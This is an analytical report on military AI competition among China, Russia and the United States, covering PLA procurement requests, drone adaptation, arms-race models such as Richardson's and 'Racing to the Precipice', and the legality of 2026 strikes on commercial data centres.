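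Corruption allegations also led China to postpone or cancel major arms contracts in 2024, according to Nan Tian of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as reported by the EurAsian Times. He was speaking about arms in general, but such delays would also hold up an AI system built into a new ship or missile, though a cheap software trial may escape them.

### Russia's fast adaptation

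Russia has strong state control but weak frontier AI, which suggests that control alone is not enough to produce advanced models. The Kremlin could decide who owned Yandex, but this did not give Russia the chips or specialists it needed to match American models.

Yet Russia has adapted drones quickly. About 16 months after the first reported combat use of the Molniya, a drone developed by volunteers, Russia was launching more than 2,000 a month. The swarms promised by Kronshtadt, which relied on state contracts, have no known use in combat. Both projects faced the same war and much the same sanctions, so these do not explain why only the Molniya succeeded. But the Molniya was a far simpler product, which may explain much of the difference.

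Ukraine fought the same war under a different political system and also adapted quickly. Stanley says it now makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each, and wants the Pentagon to copy its habit of spotting a problem at the front and sending out a fix at once. The war is therefore a better explanation for Russia's speed than the Kremlin's control over Russian firms. But soldiers and engineers also worked closely together on both sides, and it is hard to say how much of the speed came from that and how much from the war that brought them together.

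### What the PLA asks for

The fullest public evidence on what the PLA wants from AI is CSET's February 2026 study of more than 9,000 requests published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the requests using the same mix of keyword searches and language models as CSET's study of contract awards, then checked a large share by hand. They focused on command, intelligence, surveillance, targeting, communications and cyber operations, and found requests in five main areas.

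- **Decision support.** The PLA wants software that follows world events, predicts unrest and helps commanders plan. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.
- **Finding targets.** Many requests sought to combine data from satellites, drones, radar and sonar. Some asked for AI that could build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects and identify them.
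- **Psychological operations.** One notice described an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Users would be able to replace the faces of people in videos.
- **Surveillance.** The PLA asked for face and gait recognition to protect its bases, and for tools that recover deleted data from phones.
- **Communications and cyber operations.** Requests included software to jam satellite signals and to hunt for intruders on networks.

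CSET sees a pattern of the PLA trying to counter American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. This fits what China would need in a war over Taiwan, but some of the evidence is ambiguous. Sea temperature data helps with weather forecasts and fishing as well as sonar, and CSET assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer. CSET also acknowledges that the Chinese word it translates as "target" in some space requests may just mean an object for a sensor to detect.

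The study cannot show how the PLA divides its money, because CSET did not count requests by type and set aside most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers. It also did not cite individual notices, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check its readings of them. The CSET researchers' later essay shows that the PLA is also pursuing drone swarms and robot dogs.

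### Do ties change what militaries build?

All three countries want drones and decision-support software, but their emphasis differs. The Pentagon has put unusual weight on general-purpose models and on Maven. The PLA's requests cover a wider spread of specialised tools, including tools for influencing foreign populations, which the CSET researchers think distinguishes them from American decision-support projects. But public American programmes may be a poor guide to what US intelligence agencies do in secret. Russia's most visible use of AI in combat is drone guidance software.

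| | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| State control over AI firms | Broad legal powers and party branches; little public evidence that the state has used them to force military work | Strong in known cases such as Yandex; firms may not refuse certain wartime contracts | Weaker; works mainly through contracts, with punishment of one supplier |
| Uptake by the armed forces | Many purchases and trials; actual use mostly unknown | Wide use of simple guidance in drones; language models still secondary | High; 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil, and every combatant command uses Maven |
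| Main products | Decision support, sensing, surveillance and influence tools; drones | Drone navigation, target recognition and terminal guidance | General-purpose models, decision-support systems; growing investment in drones |
| Main bottleneck | Military data, testing and combat experience | Advanced chips and specialists | Security approval and computing capacity |

Much of this variation has little to do with firms' ties to the state and the military. Chinese admirals would worry about American submarines even if China had no private AI firms, and Russian engineers would have to deal with jamming and expensive chips however close those ties were.

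GenAI.mil is a clearer example of a tie changing the product. Pentagon staff needed help with documents and research both before and after December 2025, but the department switched from its own laboratories' models to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The commercial agreements replaced small military projects with large models that companies had built for the public. Private investors had paid for nearly all of that work. Frontier laboratories raised more than $120 billion in 2025, according to Stanley, which a Pentagon AI office could hardly expect to match.

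The PLA's requests for surveillance tools may show the same effect. Chinese companies have sold face and gait recognition to city authorities for years, so the PLA can ask for a product that already exists. One of its requests called for visitor terminals that exchange data with the police's private networks. The police market probably made these tools cheaper and better. No comparable civilian market exists for tracking foreign submarines, so the PLA's interest in that must come mainly from the threat they pose.

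The military also influences what companies build. Hegseth's strategy requires models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses, and makes "objectivity" one criterion for choosing them. A company that wants a contract may have to train or configure a special version, as several have done. The Pentagon also wants to train very large models on classified data in its planned data centres. These models would be military products from the start, even if commercial engineers built them.

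### Do authoritarian states gain speed from closeness?

Governments that can direct companies are often said to adopt military technology faster. The best argument for this in China's case is that Beijing can pursue one goal for decades. It can also pay firms to adapt civilian products, and it faces no equivalent of Anthropic's public refusal. Stanley told Congress that experts put Chinese state investment in energy and computing for AI at $150–300 billion in recent decades, against tens of billions in coordinated federal investment in the United States. He was arguing for more American spending, but power stations and data centres do take years to build, so a government that started early would have a real advantage.

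American procurement also supports the argument. The CSET researchers say it moves at a "glacial pace", and they fear that China's many short trials will let the PLA learn faster even when individual systems fail. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also took up months of officials' time and forced a change of supplier during a war, and the PLA would probably have had an easier negotiation with a Chinese firm.

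But control can also slow down the people it is meant to direct. War on the Rocks describes the PLA as part of a system in which political control still outweighs operational competence. According to the CSET researchers, Chinese leaders don't trust their own chain of command and want AI partly to make up for inexperienced officers. Software can't easily do that, because someone has to judge whether its advice is sound. Officers who fear blame may also be reluctant to report that an expensive system has failed, and a supplier that can't safely refuse an order may hesitate to warn that its product isn't ready.

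On frontier models, the public record favours the second argument, because American forces have used them in combat, while the evidence from China consists mostly of requests, contracts and laboratory tests. On cheap drones, it favours neither side, since Russia and Ukraine have both moved quickly. The record leaves out China's classified work, which could change these conclusions. Proof that PLA units were routinely using new models within weeks of release would be much stronger evidence of authoritarian speed than any number of requests with short deadlines.

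People who make the claim also tend to confuse two kinds of closeness. A party committee inside a company ties it more closely to the state without getting its engineers to work with soldiers. Maven and the Molniya both improved because engineers worked directly with users, under contract in a democracy for Maven and in an authoritarian state's volunteer workshops for the Molniya. The CSET researchers worry about Chinese speed, but they recommend that the Pentagon bring in field engineers and data scientists from the frontier laboratories. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to send some, and the government needed only a contract amendment to arrange it.

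## How can integration push rivals to race?

Close ties between AI firms and a military can speed up a rivalry even if they do little for that military's own weapons, because the rival reacts to what it thinks the ties mean. A rival may count a country's civilian AI as military strength. Officials may point to the other side's ties to justify their own. Firms may win contracts and lighter regulation by describing a race. A firm that holds back may be replaced by a competitor. American sources document all four to some degree. Much less is known about how officials in Beijing and Moscow respond, so it is hard to show that each side's moves drive the other's.

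### Civilian progress counted as military strength

DeepSeek, a company owned by an investment firm, released R1 as a commercial product in January 2025, on the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the release showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sacks treated a civilian model as part of a national contest, though he drew a conclusion about regulation rather than weapons.

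The American export controls of October 2022 are a bigger example. They restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those for civilian use. The Biden administration acted partly out of concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Some officials believed the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance, and on that view any large Chinese data centre is a potential military threat.

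Counting a rival's civilian AI as part of its military strength is sometimes reasonable. Military-civil fusion is meant to give the PLA access to civilian technology, and PLA units have asked for DeepSeek by name. It is harder to judge how much of a country's civilian progress its armed forces can use, and how soon. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that American laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He thought this lead meant nothing if the US military was five to ten years behind the laboratories in adopting AI. A lag of that length now looks too long for office software, since Pentagon staff have received new versions of Gemini within days, but it may still be right for weapons.

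Integration makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much a rival's military uses AI. A planner in Beijing knows that Google has agreed to put Gemini on classified networks but cannot see what anyone does with it there. It is safer for the planner to assume that the Pentagon uses it a great deal.

### A worked example

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races with equations in which each side arms in response to the other. A simplified version shows how misreading civilian AI could raise military effort on both sides. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real country. Two identical rivals each settle on a military effort x:

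x = a + k(x + tC)

- **x** is military effort, in any unit, such as billions of dollars a year. Because the rivals are identical, x stands for both a side's own effort and its rival's.
- **a** is the effort each side would make if it saw no threat from the other.
- **k** is how strongly each side reacts. If k is 0.5, a side adds half a unit for every unit it thinks its rival has.
- **C** is the rival's civilian AI effort.
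- **t** is the share of that civilian effort that a side mistakes for military effort.

Let a = 10, k = 0.5 and C = 100. If neither side makes a mistake, t is 0 and x is 20. Each side spends 10 for its own reasons and another 10 in response to its rival's 20.

If each side starts to mistake a fifth of the other's civilian AI for military AI (t = 0.2), each rival appears to have 40 units instead of 20, so each side raises its own effort to 30. Each rival then appears to have 50, so effort rises to 35, then 37.5, and settles at 40. The general solution is x = (a + ktC) / (1 − k).

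Military effort has doubled even though neither side wanted a larger force for its own sake. Half of the increase is a direct response to the mistake, and the other half comes from each side reacting to the other's reaction. If k were 0.8, the same mistake would raise effort from 50 to 130. If k were 1 or more, effort would never settle.

The model leaves out differences in rivals' size and fears, and the possibility that a strong rival might deter a state from competing at all. It measures effort as a single number, which doesn't show whether the money buys good weapons or safe ones. It also leaves out firms, so it can't represent a company lobbying for a bigger budget. The result is the same whether t, the estimate of how much civilian AI the rival's army can use, is accurate or mistaken. Integration could therefore raise x in two ways, by moving more technology into the armed forces and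 by making outsiders overestimate how much has moved. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) proposes, among other measures, an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. Such a cartel could in principle reduce t.

### Pointing to the other side

In 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, urged technology companies to work with the military on AI and warned of China's ambitions. Two years later the national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended that the Pentagon increase its AI spending fivefold and build closer ties with commercial AI providers, as Transformer recounts.

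Esper and the commission argued for closer ties at home because of China's ambitions and progress in general, not only its ties to AI firms. The CSET researchers came closer to citing those ties. They recommended bringing laboratory engineers into the Pentagon partly because they worried about the PLA's many quick trials with its suppliers.

There is some evidence that American integration also encouraged China's. Chinese officials studied the American system before Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy. They may have been copying a successful system rather than responding to a threat, but either motive would bring Chinese firms and the PLA closer together. American officials could then cite those ties as a reason to bring their own firms and military closer.

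### How firms use the China argument

The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2022, his company had won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million.

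In 2017, before OpenAI had a product to sell, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that his company could keep up only with billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer takes this account from The New Yorker.

Firms have also cited China when they wanted less regulation:

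- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting areas such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that it believes would help China gain superiority in AI.
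- OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

Companies that agree there is a race recommend opposite policies, and each policy suits the company that recommends it. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter limits on the chips they can buy. A company's view of the race is therefore a poor guide to how serious the race is, though the company may still be right, and some of the executives probably believe what they say.

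The effect of these campaigns is also hard to measure. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. ChatGPT appeared and Russia invaded Ukraine in the same period, and either could explain much of the increase.

Transformer is linked to one side of this debate through its main funder, Coefficient Giving, which also funded CSET and the research organisation RAND and has close ties to Anthropic. The article discloses these links and criticises people from that network, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for promoting the idea of a race.

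### Replacing a firm that hesitates

Other suppliers took over Project Maven after Google left in 2018, and the Pentagon moved its work to Anthropic's competitors in 2026. The PLA can similarly choose among models from several Chinese developers. A manager who expects a competitor to take the contract may decide that refusing would cost the company money and change nothing.

This mechanism mostly prevents a slowdown rather than speeding up the race, because changing suppliers takes time. The evidence for it concerns competition within one country, but the mechanism also affects rivalry between countries because it weakens one of the few restraints on each side.

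*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) offers some support for the idea that competition makes people less careful. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices. People playing a game are very different from a defence ministry, but Scharre similarly told 80,000 Hours that the PLA might take more risks with untested systems because it feels behind the United States.

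### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of this problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ (the Greek letter mu). If µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
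2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

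Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

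s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, more enmity or more teams means less safety.

The model has two other cases. In one, teams know only their own capability, and weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. In the other, all teams know each other's capability, and the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 2.

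| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

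The other patterns have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to gamble. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

### What integration changes in the model

Integration probably raises enmity between countries. An American laboratory might not mind much if a purely commercial Chinese company built a powerful system first. It would mind more if it expected the PLA to get the system. Chinese developers have the same reason to worry about Google and the Pentagon. Within a country, shared government work could reduce enmity between firms, though the American laboratories still compete hard for customers.

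Integration could raise or lower the number of teams. A government could merge its laboratories into one national project, which would usually make the race safer in this model. Neither China nor the United States has done so. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, and the Pentagon signed eight companies for its classified networks partly to avoid depending on one. Many other teams also exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries.

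The theoretical paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) finds that fragmenting the industry shifts a fixed pool of its resources towards speed. The Pentagon's policy of keeping several suppliers protects it from a refusal like Anthropic's, but it may also reward the laboratories for racing one another.

Integration both reduces and increases what teams know about each other. Classified work hides capabilities from rivals, while Google's contract requires it to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics. In the 2013 model, more secrecy should reduce the risk. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes, has nearly the opposite result. In that model, two firms facing a shared danger choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them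 to keep to a slower pace.

The two results probably differ because each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses its safety level only once, while the newer model covers a race that unfolds over time. When teams choose once, news that a rival is close can only push them to cut safety. When the race unfolds over time, a firm that is holding back needs some way to see that its rival is holding back too. The newer model seems closer to the position of the United States and China, which have been watching each other for years. If so, the secrecy that comes with military work is more likely to increase the danger than reduce it.

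A government customer can also change how much a firm gains from cutting corners. In his strategy, Hegseth tells the Pentagon to prefer speed and lets officials waive some tests, which works like a lower µ.

Both models fit the race between frontier laboratories better than they fit most military AI. The 2013 model has a finish line and one winner, but an army that puts better guidance software in its drones gains an advantage for only a few months, until the other side copies the software or learns to jam the drones.

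### Whether to call it an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that military AI competition is not an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more comparable rivals raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other, not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%.

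By that measure, military AI spending was far too small to qualify. Bloomberg Government counted about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7% of the total. Scharre later told 80,000 Hours that a share of about 1% was "not even a priority" and that the Pentagon's top priority was the F-35 fighter. He prefers the term "adoption competition" because both militaries can get similar AI and are competing over who learns to use it well.

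The American budget request for 2027 weakens the argument based on spending. The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the logistics to support them, up from $13.4 billion for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Funding for one small unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. General Pentagon funding would rise by 22.6%, well above Wallace's threshold.

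But Congress seems unlikely to provide most of the drone money. Most of it depended on reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget bills by simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). In November Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for such a bill (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). A draft described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, a large increase for the unit but a small fraction of what the Pentagon wanted.

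The broader budget is ambiguous too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the proposed total the largest annual discretionary defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation, and cites threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the reason for it. But it also puts the total at 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

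Wallace's definition also requires evidence from China. The PLA's published AI contracts grew between 2023 and 2024, but they are too small and incomplete to show whether its spending on military AI is rising abnormally fast. The definition also depends on what caused the increase. The general who presented the American drone plan cited the fighting in Ukraine, not Chinese AI. If lobbying by AI firms drove part of the American increase, Wallace would exclude that part as domestic, although Beijing would feel just as threatened by the weapons.

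Scharre's figure of 0.7% is therefore out of date, but the public numbers still don't establish an arms race in his sense. He nonetheless describes the competition as a security dilemma, and fears that militaries will automate decisions to keep up with each other until people can no longer control the fighting. He also fears that they will skip tests. When the Pentagon was developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft, schedule pressure led it to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

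Similar pressure may be building with autonomous weapons. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a warning that the Pentagon is combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its main directive on such weapons "was not designed to contemplate".

### The danger of race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous whether or not anyone was racing. People who believe they are in a race have a reason to skip safety work and postpone rules. Rivals who hear the same language may conclude that they have to hurry too, which makes conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation instead. Scharre also advises governments not to talk about an "AI arms race", because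 the phrase could tempt other states to cut corners.

The White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Just after the plan was published, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai say that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety limits, Transformer reports. This is only one remark, but it describes the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted.

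Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Chinese policy offers some evidence that it is a fiction. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Several Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they have much less money than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

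So far, China's published plans count against the claim that talk of an AI race creates one. American officials and companies have talked about a race since 2017, yet those plans still do not centre on AGI. However, the plans also barely cover military AI, which the PLA is clearly pursuing. American commanders would still worry about Chinese drone swarms if officials avoided the word "race", and officials need some way to describe a real competitor to the public.

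A more practical warning is that race talk spreads doubtful beliefs about the rival. Scharre often hears in Washington that China will automate its forces more readily because an authoritarian government doesn't trust its people. He told 80,000 Hours that the current and former Chinese officers he meets are sceptical of AI and want people to supervise it. Their leaders may think differently, and the officers may be guarded when talking to an American. But if the Pentagon believed that China would automate more readily, it would have a reason to automate first.

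### Bureaucracy and oversight as brakes

Closer ties could also slow a race. A company that works for the military has to deal with security reviews, purchasing rules and legislators who can withhold money. In 2023, for example, the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme to counter China with thousands of cheap drones. By 2025 the programme had no permanent home or reliable funding, and critics in Congress were complaining about the lack of progress, according to Defense One (2026). The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and gave its work to the autonomous warfare group, whose huge budget request then ran into trouble in Congress.

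Beijing also restrains Chinese companies. According to Scharre, it has limited what they can do with consumers' data because it does not want them to have the same spying powers as the government. Chinese developers may therefore have less of a data advantage than Americans often assume.

Governments can also use their influence over firms to ask them to be more careful. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Access to the White House made the accord possible, but the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". This oversight is weak, and it came from a government that was urging the same companies to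 go faster.

A slow military program can still be careless, however. Scharre cites the F-35, which took 25 years to get from first concept to first deployment but went into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's top purchasing official later called that decision "acquisition malpractice". An AI system could likewise spend years waiting for money and approval and then reach soldiers without proper tests.

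Bureaucratic delay may not reassure a rival either. China's planners could read in April 2026 that the Pentagon wanted to spend more than $50 billion on drones and autonomy. The Senate's draft seven months later provided far less, but by then a cautious planner would probably have started preparing for the larger figure.

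## Do firms tied to the state become military targets?

In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and by October Russia and Ukraine were bombing each other's commercial data centres, including Yandex's. Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a lawful target only if armed forces use it, or are going to use it, in a way that helps them fight. The firm's ties to a state are not enough. There is no public evidence that the Amazon or Yandex sites met the legal test. But close ties between a firm and a military make it more plausible to claim that the firm's data centres help the military fight, and secrecy makes that claim hard to disprove.

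### The October 2026 strikes

On 8 October Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The data centre is next door to the workshops of Sasta, a machinery maker that works for Russia's defence industry, so observers were not sure at first that Ukraine had meant to hit Yandex, according to Feoktistov (2026) in *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner*. Four more strikes over the next ten days removed that doubt. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press report, lists all five.

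| Date | Site | Company | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | Shut down completely; housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Partly disabled |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Shut down completely; housed the third supercomputer |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sber | Hit while under construction; the bank said its services were unaffected |
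| 18 October | St Petersburg | Serves the social network VKontakte | Company disclosed little about the damage |

The sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times. Most services were working again by mid-November, but the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex restored 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported that the rest is permanently lost, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days.

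It is less clear whether the strikes damaged the supercomputers, which Yandex uses to train AI models. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, and four specialists thought the fans had probably drawn in soot, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit the boards (Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development*, 2026). Russia's chip shortage meant that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. On 26 October Yandex said that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026). Yandex had good reason to reassure its customers, but the specialists were inferring the damage largely from how the buildings work. The machines were still offline that day, so Yandex's statement did not settle whether they were damaged.

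The government helped Yandex recover. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, said his ministry had helped provide extra sites for the company's key systems, according to The Moscow Times' *Government Says It Helped Yandex Migrate Systems After Data Center Attacks* (2026). Yandex stressed that it had spent years building its own backup capacity. Shadayev also outlined plans to protect the remaining sites with the Defence Ministry's help. The state can also seize the business of a data centre owner who fails to protect the site from drones, Feoktistov reports.

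### Ukraine's stated reason

Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026) reports that Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies since late September. Russia's Defence Ministry called the strikes "a forced digital detox". President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centres and added, "We hit back," but declined to give details.

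Zelensky did not say that the Russian army used the Yandex sites. But he had given a military reason for an earlier campaign against warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries, which he said supplied drone parts. If that claim was true, the warehouses were lawful targets, as the legal journal Just Security explained.

Zelensky came closest to naming a benefit beyond retaliation when he said there was "less hatred" on social media as a result of the strikes. Meduza (2026), which reported the remark, also cited cybersecurity experts who said that traffic from Russian bots fell to 49% of its usual level after the strikes. Even if the bots ran on Yandex's servers, their operators could have rented space there like any other customer. Online propaganda is also only distantly connected to the fighting.

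Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes the attacks as part of a wider effort to damage the Russian economy by hitting its largest businesses. Yandex may therefore have been a target mainly because so many Russians depend on it. Zelensky did not mention the Kremlin's influence over the company's ownership when he explained the strikes.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

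Iran had already attacked an American cloud company. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, possibly by a drone that hit something nearby. In September Amazon said it had permanently lost the customer data in one of its three UAE zones and in all of its Bahrain zones. It was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*.

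Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attacks and said the sites supported US military and intelligence networks, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). On 5 March US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Six days later Tasnim, a semi-official Iranian news agency, listed dozens of sites in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The list included data centres owned by Microsoft and Google, The Intercept (2026) reported. Tasnim also warned that American companies that had supplied technology to Israel's military were legitimate targets, according to SMEX, a digital rights group.

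Iran named companies as targets because of their military ties, which Ukraine did not do with Yandex. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle do all hold Pentagon cloud contracts, but nobody has shown that the US military used the buildings Iran hit. Iran's claim is less likely because the Pentagon generally requires cloud suppliers to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, though officials can grant exceptions.

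### The legal test

The legal test for whether something is a military target comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but lawyers regard its definition of a military target as binding on every state through custom. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply the definition to cloud computing in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. An attacker must answer four questions before it strikes.

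1. Does the site "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use? For a data centre, "use" means what it does now and "purpose" what it will do later. Storing military intelligence or running a targeting model would count.
2. Would destroying it bring "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time? A speculative benefit is not enough.
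3. Would the expected harm to civilians be excessive compared with that advantage?
4. Could the attacker get the same advantage with less harm, for example through a cyberattack on particular servers?

If the attacker is in doubt about the first two, the prevailing view is that it must treat the site as civilian. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had struck "to identify the role" of the data centres, but Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish a site's role before the attack.

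An owner's contract with an army does not make a building a military target, because the building itself must serve the military. In the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), the lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues similarly that evidence that one Wildberries warehouse serves the military does not justify bombing the company's others. Neither does the tax the company pays or the pressure its ruin would put on the Kremlin. The United States takes a broader view, under which industries that sustain a war, such as oil refining, can also be targets. Khachatryan notes that Ukraine has not argued for that view.

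### A building with mixed customers

Suppose one data centre hosts an army's targeting model, a hospital's patient records and a taxi app. Most lawyers think the military use makes the whole building a military objective. They disagree about how much weight to give harm to the other customers when judging whether an attack is lawful.

The United States and Israel treat a building that cannot be divided as one target, so an attacker need not separately weigh damage to a hospital's servers inside it. The attacker must still consider people in and around the building and any foreseeable deaths or injuries elsewhere. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants the attacker to weigh damage to the civilian servers. Under either approach, mere inconvenience, such as a taxi app that stops working, would not make an attack unlawful, but leaving a hospital unable to treat patients might.

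*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. It says that bombing a mixed site risks being indiscriminate even if an army uses it, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), accepts that a mixed site may be a lawful target, but it too found no public information that the Gulf sites were supporting military operations.

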